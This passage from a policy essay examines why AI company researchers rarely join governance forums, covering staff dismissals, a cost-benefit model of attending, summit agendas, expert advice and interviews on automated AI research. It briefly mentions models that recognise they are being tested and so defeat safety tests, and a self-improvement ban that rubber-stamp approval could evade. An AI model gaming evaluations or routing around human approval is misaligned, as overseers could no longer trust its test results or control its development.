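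The dismissals could discourage others in either case. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the easiest response is to have fewer of them. Korbak reported hearing from former colleagues who were now afraid to talk to third parties, but Korbak is involved in the dispute, and a survey of employees would be stronger evidence. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, in a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

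Anthropic's arrangement with METR offers an example of such a rule. Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to that of employees and told its own staff to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). The rule is restrictive on one important subject, but a researcher can apply it during a conversation without consulting a lawyer.

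In an earlier case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his claim that the document was a harmless brainstorming paper he had shared with three outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he also said the company objected to his discussing policy with outsiders, including a think tank. Aschenbrenner maintained that OpenAI's normal practice allowed such conversations, and several dozen former colleagues reportedly agreed. If his account is accurate, OpenAI held an ordinary governance conversation against a researcher who believed it was permitted.

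### Why companies are careful

Companies have good security reasons for some of these limits, since a rival or a foreign government could save years of work by stealing a model's design. Weeks before the 2026 dismissals, authorities had arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, The Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI was also trying to find out who had given the press details of a new model. A security team that sees several leaks at once may recognize that a harmless-looking fact would fill a gap in a competitor's knowledge, even if the researcher who shares it does not.

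Companies also worry that listeners will take one employee's opinion for company policy. The two are hard to separate, as political giving at OpenAI shows. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told staff that they could express their own beliefs about whom to support, but that the company itself would not fund political committees. Gold reported that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a group supporting President Trump. Many people will treat a president's donation as a sign of what the company wants. A staff scientist has less influence, but a diplomat who has never met anyone else from OpenAI could easily mistake the scientist's views for the company's. Organisers can reduce this risk by stating on the programme that a speaker appears in a personal capacity.

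Another reason to keep researchers' names off a public programme is to protect them from harassment, especially when the subject is war or mass unemployment. This justifies letting them decline an invitation or attend a closed session instead, but it is a weaker reason to stop someone who understands the risk and wants to speak.

### Staff who disagree in public

Many researchers nevertheless criticise their employers openly. Before the dismissals, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and then that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of OpenAI's reasons for firing them, credits the company with letting many employees post freely over the years. In their open letter, the researchers described open disagreement as part of what had made OpenAI special and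 worried that the norms were changing, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

Colleagues sometimes defend this freedom even when they reject the opinion. In an online discussion about racing to build superintelligence, one OpenAI researcher who opposed any ban or pause on AI development supported a colleague's right to speak out on the subject, and wanted employees at every AI company to feel free to do so. Support from someone who disagrees is better evidence of a tolerant culture than a company's statement that it welcomes debate.

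*Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence of employers' tolerance than its number of signatures suggests. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that both companies welcomed its aims, while Meta declined to comment. Employees took little risk by joining their own bosses. The personal comments beneath the statement are better evidence, because signatories used them to disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

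Military work is a harder test, because employees asked their companies to refuse terms that an important customer wanted. In early 2026 more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking Google to rule out surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic, which was resisting the Pentagon on the same points. Separately, about 175 Google employees and nearly 50 from OpenAI published an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's terms, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Liguori, who resigned from Google later that year, still described colleagues as "scared of retaliation". Signing a letter with many colleagues is also safer than speaking at a UN session, where one person has to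 answer for everything they say.

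## What a researcher gains and loses by attending

A researcher whose employer has approved a trip to a governance forum still has to decide whether to go. The trip takes time from other work and may annoy someone at the company. It will probably change nothing, but there is a small chance of improving a rule, and the researcher may benefit personally. Rough estimates of these gains and losses help explain why the same person might turn down a summit and accept a drafting meeting.

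### A rule for deciding

Under a simple decision rule, a researcher attends when

pV + B > T + R

Here p is the chance that attending changes an outcome, such as the wording of a testing requirement, and V is how much the researcher values that change. B is the private benefits, such as useful contacts. T is the value of the time the researcher gives up. R is the expected harm from a bad reaction by a manager, a journalist or colleagues, or the chance of that reaction multiplied by the damage it would do.

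V is the hardest term to estimate. It measures, in money, how much the researcher cares about the change, including any concern for other people. Two colleagues at the same company could reasonably give it very different values.

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from a survey:

| | Week-long summit | Two-day drafting meeting, cleared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the outcome (p) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
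| Value of the change (V) | $5 million | $5 million |
| pV | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Private benefits (B) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of time (T) | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| Expected cost of a bad reaction (R) | $10,000 (2% of $500,000) | $2,500 (0.5% of $500,000) |
| Gains minus costs | –$40,000 | +$11,500 |

The researcher stays home from the summit and goes to the drafting meeting.

Small improvements would not make the summit worth attending. Even if the employer removed all risk of a bad reaction, the researcher would still be $30,000 short. Cutting the visit to one day and clearing it in advance would bring the trip within $500 of breaking even. The drafting meeting is worth attending mostly because p, the researcher's chance of changing something, is higher there. If p were only 0.1%, the gains would fall to $10,000 against costs of $18,500, and staying home would again be the better choice.

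The result also depends heavily on V. A researcher who thought the change was worth $50 million would go to the summit, because pV alone would be $50,000. But a researcher that worried about AI could probably also work on the problem in the lab. If a week of safety experiments had a similar chance of preventing a similar harm, the researcher would have to count the lost experiments as part of T, and the summit would again not be worth attending.

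Some researchers attend for reasons other than what they expect to gain or lose. Political scientists who explain voting by weighing gains and losses usually have to add a sense of duty, because the chance of casting the deciding vote is too small to explain why so many people vote. A researcher may likewise feel obliged to help when a government asks. Some are curious, since few engineers have seen a treaty negotiation. An employer may also send a researcher. The company then pays for the time and has little reason to punish the researcher for speaking, but it decides whether to send anyone based on its own view of which changes are valuable.

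### What a week away costs

The example's $8,000 a day comes to about $2 million a year over 250 working days, which is high even for a frontier AI company, but not absurd. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compensation spending averaged $106,920 a month per employee, across everyone on the payroll, in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly $1.28 million a year, or $5,100 per working day. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, cautions that the figure is not take-home pay, since about $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion was stock.

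OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee, which Fore (2026) described in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* as the highest of any technology start-up in history. Competition for staff explains much of this. Jacobs recounted in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that Meta offered some senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people away from OpenAI, which responded with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions.

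These sums show what a week of a researcher's time is worth to the employer. They overstate what the researcher personally loses, because salaried employees are normally paid during work trips. The researcher's personal losses are harder to value in money. Colleagues may finish an experiment without the researcher, or a rival company may publish the idea first.

Long working hours make any absence harder. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week (Olson and Bobrowsky (2025), *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, as printed in Mint). At that pace, a week at a summit means missing as much work as in two ordinary weeks. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, described the job as trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years", according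 to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. Some of the people interviewed had become multimillionaires and said they had no time to enjoy the money. They could easily afford an unpaid week in Geneva, but they are short of time.

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic gave the BBC similar accounts in 2026, describing development pushes that lasted for weeks and took more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026). One former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours most weeks. These are recollections from a few people, and those with the worst schedules may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the two reports came ten months apart and broadly agree. Timing may also matter, since a researcher might manage two days away between model releases but not during a push.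 A summit's host fixes the date many months ahead, to suit heads of government.

Some researchers also believe that AI will very soon surpass people at most work. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI until 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel that "we can't be standing around writing" papers. Attending a plenary would presumably seem an even worse use of time. This belief counts mainly against forums that will not produce anything in time. It can also be a reason to take part in governance, because if the most dangerous systems are two years away, a rule that takes effect next spring is worth more than almost anything a researcher could publish by then.

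Pay also affects R, the expected cost of a bad reaction. The example put the damage at $500,000, but an OpenAI employee who lost a job over a careless remark could forfeit a year of future stock awards worth $1.5 million. At the same 2% risk, R would rise from $10,000 to $30,000. But the competition that pushed up pay also makes it easier to find another job. A well-known researcher could probably replace most of the income within months, while a junior engineer on a work visa might not. Speakers whose remarks pass an employer's review face less risk, but the review adds to the time they spend.

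### Careers reward models and papers

Private benefits could outweigh these drawbacks, as they do for academic conferences, but governance forums offer a company researcher much less. Employers pay for better models. Meta's recruits from OpenAI included Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, but nobody appears to have received a comparable offer for improving a code of practice.

Performance reviews also discourage attendance. The former OpenAI employee quoted by TechSpot called the company's reviews "super cut-throat" and said they could lead to sudden layoffs. If that is accurate, a researcher on a weak project would risk being laid off by spending a week on something reviewers do not count. A company could easily change this by counting public service as part of the job, as many universities do.

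Researchers also care what other researchers think of them. Adam Gleave, who founded the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people in machine learning have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference begins, and that standing in the field increasingly depends on attention there. A good result can reach thousands of peers in a day under its author's name. An engineer who persuades a drafting group to replace an unworkable test gets no such credit, because the final text belongs to the group. If the change works well, people are also unlikely to notice the problem it prevented.

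The private benefits are larger for some people. A researcher considering a move into government or a think tank can meet future colleagues at a forum, and someone who designs safety tests may learn what regulators plan to require. For a researcher close to leaving their job, B might be worth far more than $5,000, and their employer's disapproval would matter less.

Chief executives attend summits even though their time is worth more than a researcher's, because they get much more in return. At the Paris summit in 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion European fund. Unlike a staff scientist, a chief executive at such a summit can look for customers, sites for data centres and friendlier regulation, and can make a commitment on the spot that a minister will want to announce.

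### How little a guest can change

At a typical leaders' summit, diplomats negotiate the declaration in advance and politicians read prepared speeches, so even an expert who arrives on the opening day can influence very little.

The Paris summit shows how small the chance can be that a researcher's attendance changes the outcome. By the first morning, delegates were discussing a leaked version of the organisers' planned statement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, described it as vague and without firm commitments in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The Times reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. In the end, the United States and Britain refused to sign. Governments settled each of these points for political reasons, and it is hard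 to see how an engineer from Google DeepMind could have changed any of them by being in Paris.

Technical discussion took place away from the main event. According to RUSI, participating organisations hastily arranged sessions in hotels around the city, where they presented emerging security threats and companies' safety plans. The new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. A company researcher might well have found the hotel sessions worthwhile for the information and contacts they offered, but that would count towards B, since nothing said there was likely to reach the declaration.

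Slow calendars lower p further. Sixteen months separate the New Delhi summit from the next one in Geneva, and Batson says major advances in AI arrive every few months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Exaggerating to make his point, he said that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. On that scale, a researcher who raised a problem in New Delhi would wait the equivalent of sixteen years for the next meeting. Scientific assessments also run on long cycles.

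Experts have better odds of influencing the outcome in a drafting group, because the final wording is still open, but the odds also depend on the group's size. Someone who expected only an average share of influence among the thousand or so participants in the EU's code of practice might put p nearer to 0.1% than to the example's 0.5%, and would stay home. An expert who has run the test in question could expect a higher p at a meeting of twenty people that needs that experience.

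The reasoning so far counts only the influence a researcher has at a single meeting. But an official who ignores an engineer's advice in February may telephone that engineer in September, when a model has done something alarming. The value of a first visit may therefore come mostly from later conversations. A researcher who plans to attend once and never speak to the officials again should not count that value.

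### From safety to trade promotion

Critics of the summits argue that the agenda has moved away from anything a safety researcher could help with. RUSI's account lists three aims that governments had for the 2023 Bletchley meeting, all suited to technical staff: a firmer scientific understanding of frontier risks, a place for companies to present and improve their safety plans, and cooperation on dangers that cross borders. In Paris, by contrast, the opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh belongs to the AI safety community and admits he misjudged the political mood beforehand, so the disappointment in his commentary is partly personal, but the programme did change.

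Nadesalingam's 2026 opinion article *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* goes further and compares the recent summits to a trade fair, with rows of corporate stands and technology firms lobbying governments to buy AI. Nadesalingam reports that about 150 academics attended the New Delhi summit, against many hundreds of people from industry. Prime Minister Narendra Modi held a separate round table with chief executives, but university researchers got nothing equivalent. Nadesalingam, an associate professor who wants academics back at the centre, doesn't say how many of the industry visitors were engineers. Some may have been company researchers, though a trade fair gives companies more reason to send salespeople than scientists.

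Nadesalingam also points out that every summit since Bletchley has dropped the word "Safety" from its title. But the larger change came after the word was first dropped, in Paris. Seoul had already dropped it, yet companies made the most specific promises of the series there, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

A broader agenda is defensible because most of the countries at these meetings build no frontier models, and their governments want to know whether AI can help their schools, hospitals and farms. A summit only about extreme risks would offer them little. RUSI's commentary partly accepts this argument. It advised against trying to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's aims, arguing that mixing safety with growth and inclusion would produce a confused programme and weak results. Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred separate meetings on safety and security, with technical experts closely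 involved. Based on the figures in the example, a company researcher would also prefer separate meetings.

### Why people avoid unfamiliar venues

The decision rule assumes that researchers weigh up each invitation. Many probably don't, because attending governance forums seems foreign to them. A similar reluctance has kept some AI safety researchers out of academic publishing, and the reasons they gave are better documented than any for avoiding governance forums.

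David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, urged several safety researchers outside universities to write up their work for machine-learning conferences. Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, boiled their answers down to three:

- Everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.
- They did not know how to write a machine-learning paper.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

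Krueger called the account stylised and excluded people at the large AI companies from it, so it can serve only as a parallel case. Most company researchers know how to write papers, for instance, but few know how to propose an amendment, or which of the forty people in a drafting session has the authority to accept it. They are certainly busy, and they may feel that the colleagues who matter work at their own company.

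Readers of the post disagreed about whether these were the real reasons. Krueger suggested that staying out of journals also protects people from competition, because newcomers to the subject then have to talk to them. One commenter thought it much more likely that academic writing wasn't worth the trouble, or that people exaggerated the trouble because they found the process boring and frustrating. Another, who works on neuroscience and AI, said they had reached far more neuroscientists through online posts and direct conversation than they would have through journal papers.

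Each explanation calls for a different response from a forum's organisers. If the work isn't worth the trouble, they have to make the meeting more useful. If researchers overestimate the trouble, a short, well-run first visit could change their minds. And if people can advise officials just as well through a call or a written comment, organisers have no reason to insist on attendance.

People who recruit technical staff into AI policy say that many computer scientists are averse to politics. They find it unpleasant to think about and assume that nothing they do will affect it. They make that assumption without checking it. The recruiters add that the aversion can fade, and that technical people often do well in advocacy once they work beside someone who understands institutions. However, the recruiters mainly see people who agreed to try the work, and they have an interest in sounding encouraging.

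According to a later comment on *Publish or perish*, the field moved significantly towards academic publication in the two years after Krueger wrote the post. The comment does not show that the post caused the change, but it gives some reason for hope, since habits in this field can evidently change within a couple of years.

### Who pays for good rules

Suppose a researcher attends and persuades a drafting group to drop a test that would have blocked harmless models and passed dangerous ones. Every company and researcher then works under a better rule, but only the researcher who attended lost the time and took the risk. Economists call this a free-rider problem. People can enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it, so too few contribute.

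If 100 colleagues of the traveller in the summit example also value the change at $5 million each, the traveller's attendance gives each of them an expected benefit of $5,000, or $500,000 altogether, at a personal loss of $40,000. The group would gain from sending someone, yet each member is better off staying home and hoping that somebody else will go. If the colleagues contributed $500 each, the traveller would end up $10,000 ahead and every colleague $4,500 ahead, but usually nobody organises such a collection.

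A commenter on Krueger's post made the same argument about publishing. Most of a paper's benefit goes to other people, so its value to the author is the wrong test of whether to write it if the aim is to make AI safe. The argument is weaker for altruistic researchers, who already include everybody's benefit in V and will sometimes attend when a self-interested colleague would not.

Companies face the problem as well. If Anthropic lends an engineer to a drafting group for two weeks, OpenAI and Google benefit from the improved rule while keeping their own engineers at work. Yet companies send many policy staff to governance forums. A company that can tilt a rule in its own favour keeps much of the benefit, so it has good reason to pay someone to attend. Forums are therefore likely to get plenty of advice that helps a particular company and too little that helps everyone equally, such as a frank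 account of why a widely used test doesn't work.

A drafting group needs only a few people who understand how frontier models behave, and a fiftieth would add almost nothing. A researcher's absence therefore hurts others only while the group lacks those few.

### Researchers who do not want rules

Better meetings will not attract everyone. Some company researchers are indifferent to regulation and regard it as somebody else's job. For them V is close to zero, and in the drafting example they would weigh $5,000 of private benefits against $18,500 of costs. Even if the meeting were shortened to one day, their costs would exceed their benefits by $5,500. Organisers could bring them in only by offering something unrelated to the rules, such as money or professional recognition.

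Opponents of regulation are in a different position, because stopping a bad rule is also a change worth making. An engineer who believes that a licensing scheme would wreck open research may put V as high as a colleague who fears extinction, and might attend a small drafting meeting to argue against most of the draft. Organisers who make attendance easier should expect some opponents to come, and can learn from them which requirements would be costly to follow. Others object to the whole enterprise and would not want to lend it their names, whatever the format.

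Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers fall into each group. The *Pacing the Frontier* request, with more than 1,300 signatures, gives a rough upper limit on one kind of active support. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees when Jacobs reported on its stock awards, and Anthropic's pay figures imply about 5,300. Even if every signature had come from those two companies, only about one employee in seven would have signed. Many of the rest do not do research, some may not have seen the request, and some may want rules but dislike that particular text. Still, the low share is a reason not to treat the signatories as typical.

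Worry about the technology appears to extend beyond the signatories. In November 2026 Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The report, summarised in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), also described arguments over whether to train new frontier models at all. People involved in these arguments care about the outcome, but they may see their own company as the best place to argue, because a colleague there can delay a release and a diplomat in Geneva cannot.

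Uninterested researchers are less of a problem for organisers than they first appear, because a drafting group with twenty seats needs only a few well-informed engineers. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could probably fill those seats many times over. The harder problem is that those who come will tend to have strong views, since a high V makes the trip worthwhile. Officials could easily mistake the most alarmed researchers, or the most hostile to regulation, for a fair sample of their profession.

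## What researchers know that rule-makers need

A drafting group that finds a few willing company researchers still has to decide what to ask them. Some of its questions are political, such as how much risk a country should accept for faster progress, and engineers have no special right to answer those. Others depend on facts about how AI systems behave, and company researchers may be the only people who know them. Scholars of expert advice have long studied how to separate the two kinds of question and how technical knowledge reaches rule-makers.

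### What makes advice useful

A knowledge broker translates between the people who produce knowledge and the people who make decisions. The political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for experts (Pielke, in *SERIES: Making sense of science in policy and politics*). A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers, an issue advocate argues for one course of action, and an honest broker sets out the available options. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists the possible trips and leaves the choice to the customer.

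A company researcher might take on several of these roles in one afternoon, explaining how often a safety test misses deception, then laying out three ways to slow automated research, then calling for one of them. Pielke sees nothing wrong with open advocacy, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as a scientific finding. An engineer who tells a committee that a reporting rule is technically impossible, when it would only be expensive, is engaging in stealth advocacy, perhaps without noticing. Pielke also doubts that one person can arbitrate or broker well on a contested subject, because everyone has biases and gaps in their knowledge. Committees do it better, which is a reason to invite several little-known researchers from different companies instead of one famous one.

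Governments listen to experts most when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, used this to explain how networks of specialists shaped agreements on the ozone layer and nuclear arms control. Haas calls these networks epistemic communities. Their members are professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They explain the problem to officials and propose solutions. If they also gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their influence lasts.

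AI researchers as a whole don't meet this definition. They largely agree on how to judge an experiment, but they disagree about which dangers are real and what governments should do. The part of the governance community that worries about catastrophic risk comes closer to meeting it. Haas also accepted that the distribution of power limits how far states follow experts, and one case study in the same collection found that experts could agree only on matters that weren't politically contested. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that later scholars had mostly applied the idea to groups of scientists, although Haas's definition covers other professions too.

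The most useful test of advice comes from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003), which concluded that knowledge is more likely to influence action if it is credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Credible advice rests on sound evidence, relevant advice answers the question the decision-maker faces, and legitimate advice comes from a process that the people affected regard as fair. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on warning the public about eruptions, Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies and found that scientists and officials often disagree about what counts as reliable evidence or a convincing argument.

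Relevance, credibility and legitimacy can conflict. A company researcher's account of an unreleased model would be highly relevant to a group drafting rules for such models, and it would be credible if someone outside the company could check the data. But people outside the industry may doubt its legitimacy, because the researcher's employer stands to gain from a lenient rule. Adding consumer groups and university critics to the meeting would help, but it would slow the discussion and might produce a vaguer answer. Conflict-of-interest rules are another partial remedy.

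### From a question to a rule

Requiring extra checks on the most powerful AI models is a policy decision for legislators, but working out which models are the most powerful is a technical question. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Lawyers then turn this threshold into a duty for the developer to notify the European Commission. Finally, someone has to check whether developers can follow the rule and officials can enforce it. If they can't, engineers have to reconsider the technical question.

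Many early AI rules did poorly at this last step. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research, and found that several requirements assumed tools that did not yet exist. For example, developers could count the computing operations used in their own training runs, but regulators could not detect a large run that nobody reported. The EU and the United States wanted tests for dangerous abilities, but no test existed for many risks. Chinese regulators told companies to keep a system's output in line with approved values, which no technique could guarantee.

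Reuel and colleagues divided the work that needs technical experts into setting priorities, turning them into concrete requirements, and enforcing those requirements. In their best example of failure, engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software was wrongly classed as low-risk and so escaped closer scrutiny. Tight budgets and pressure from industry also contributed, so better engineers alone might not have prevented the mistake.

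Since 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration has begun dismantling the American executive order that Reuel and colleagues analysed, and 31 US states have set up committees to study AI. The EU now has its code of practice, and outside testers have much more access to companies. But many of the tests have become too easy for the models. An Anthropic essay, reposted by 53AI, describes a benchmark that asks models to reproduce the results of published papers. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost every time fifteen months later. Officials already lacked tests for many dangers in 2024, and they now also need new tests every year or so.

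The training threshold has also become dated. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, a report by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心 (2026). He added that people often overestimated the figure. A legislator who assumed that every frontier model exceeded 10²⁶ operations by then, and set a threshold there, would have missed most of that year's Claude models, and nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected the assumption with confidence.

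### What outsiders cannot read

Published papers are little help on several subjects, including training budgets and, most obviously, unreleased models. The charts of Anthropic's training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) end with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. An official who relied on public models would have had an outdated picture.

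Companies disclose some of this when they choose. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered events only up to mid-July, described an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, up from 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Outsiders first learned of Mythos from a leak, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #162*.

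Internal use matters because a company can speed up its own research with a model that the public never sees. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge (The Korea Times, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, 2026). A company researcher could explain how much of the research consists of choosing experiments and interpreting results, and whether people still read the code before they merge it. Without that explanation, an official might take the figure to mean that AI does 80% of the research.

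Company researchers can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as evidence about this speedup. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to non-public evidence and concluded that the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. A forum that asked a few engineers how much faster they had become would have the same problem. It would do better to ask for records of how long comparable projects took before and after a new model arrived.

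Failed tests are even harder to find in print. These include safety tests that a model fails and tests that don't work, because the model recognises that it is being tested or because every new model gets full marks. Researchers see both kinds of failure in their work, but neither makes an attractive paper, and Google DeepMind staff have described pressure to hold back results that showed its models performing poorly. A list of tests that several companies tried and abandoned might help a drafting group more than another successful benchmark, because it would keep the group from writing one of those tests into a standard.

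Officials also know little about how much safeguards set developers back. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* discloses that in September 2026 the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. How much a delay sets a company back depends on facts that only the company has. Suppose a rule makes developers wait 30 days before using a new model in their own research. If the model would have made the team 20% faster, they lose about six days' work at the old pace. If it would have tripled their speed, they lose 60. Companies that would accept the rule in the first case might be tempted to cheat in the second, so the drafters need to know which case they are in.

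### What company research neglects

Company researchers know much less about some subjects than their reputation suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability.

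The universities produced more of these safety papers than the companies, 795 against 383, but the companies had more influence, as measured by citations. Across all the generative AI research, after dividing credit among co-authors, company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers 22. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety work, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The sample includes only eleven institutions, chosen for their importance, so it can't show how much good work exists elsewhere.

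Most company safety research concerns models before release, especially how to train them to behave well and how to test them. Strauss and colleagues searched paper titles and abstracts for high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of them. About nine company papers covered medicine, and six covered behavioural problems such as flattery and addictive design. None covered users who become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it, although families were already suing over such cases.

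The exact percentages are uncertain because keyword searches miss papers that use other words, and because the researchers used an AI model to sort the safety papers. Companies may also study these problems without publishing anything, and they hold the best evidence on them, including records of real conversations, reports of failures and the data used to adjust models. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little commercial reason to publish evidence of harm caused by their own products.

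Organisers should choose guests whose experience fits the question. A group writing rules for medical chatbots needs an engineer who has read the complaints from hospitals, along with doctors and patients who have used the product. It would learn little from a famous expert on training methods.

### Twenty-five researchers on automated AI research

Interviews provide direct evidence of what company researchers think about one question, the automation of AI research itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.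 Participants were anonymous by default and could check their quotations before publication.

Twenty of the 25 researchers ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up every other danger, possibly too fast for people to understand or regulate the results. Seventeen described a similar path from tools that help programmers, to systems that handle parts of a project, to systems that run whole projects alone. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep the models for internal use.

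Company and university researchers disagreed about how hard the path would be. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear route through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as teaching a model to tell a great research idea from a mediocre one. One academic said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors at increasing speed, risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company leaders encouraged their staff to discuss it.

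Company researchers said they had seen confident objections fail year after year. Sceptics replied that believers choose to work at these companies, and that companies with investors to please have reason to exaggerate. Events since the interviews have mostly supported the company view. By 2026, METR could say only that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, the limit of its tests, and OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. But several participants expected shortages of data or computing power to be the real constraint on AI's ability to keep improving itself, and neither result shows that AI can avoid them.

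Participants disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when crossed. They worried that a limit precise enough to enforce would miss the real danger, that nobody could verify compliance, and that any date for introducing it would be too early or too late. Many preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company had automated its research. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured such measures, but the results identify only five who clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. The count of five is the safer guide to how many would choose transparency over red lines.

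The sample was not random and probably over-represented people who already took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, because some invitations went to people who had written about it and ten participants came through professional contacts and recommendations. Field developed the categories for sorting the answers with no second person to check them, and an AI model sorted the answers for the charts. With only seven current company researchers, one different answer would move that group's result by 14 percentage points. These limits make the study weak evidence of how many researchers accept each argument, though it is still good evidence of which arguments they make.

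It also shows that some company researchers will talk about governance when it takes an hour and they aren't named, though only 14% of those invited took part.

### Redrafting a red line

Field and colleagues showed some participants a proposal that illustrates how a technical objection can affect a draft. At a meeting in Beijing, the International Dialogues on AI Safety had called for a ban on any AI system being able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The political aim is to keep people in charge of how AI develops, and few would object to that.

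The first difficulty is the word "improve". Engineers already run automatic searches for better training settings, which improve a model with little human involvement. One participant pointed out that a compiler, which turns code into instructions for a chip, does something similar when it makes the code faster. A strict reading of the ban could cover both. Yet a company could arguably comply while letting a model design its own successor, as long as an employee clicked "approve" at every stage, even without reading anything.

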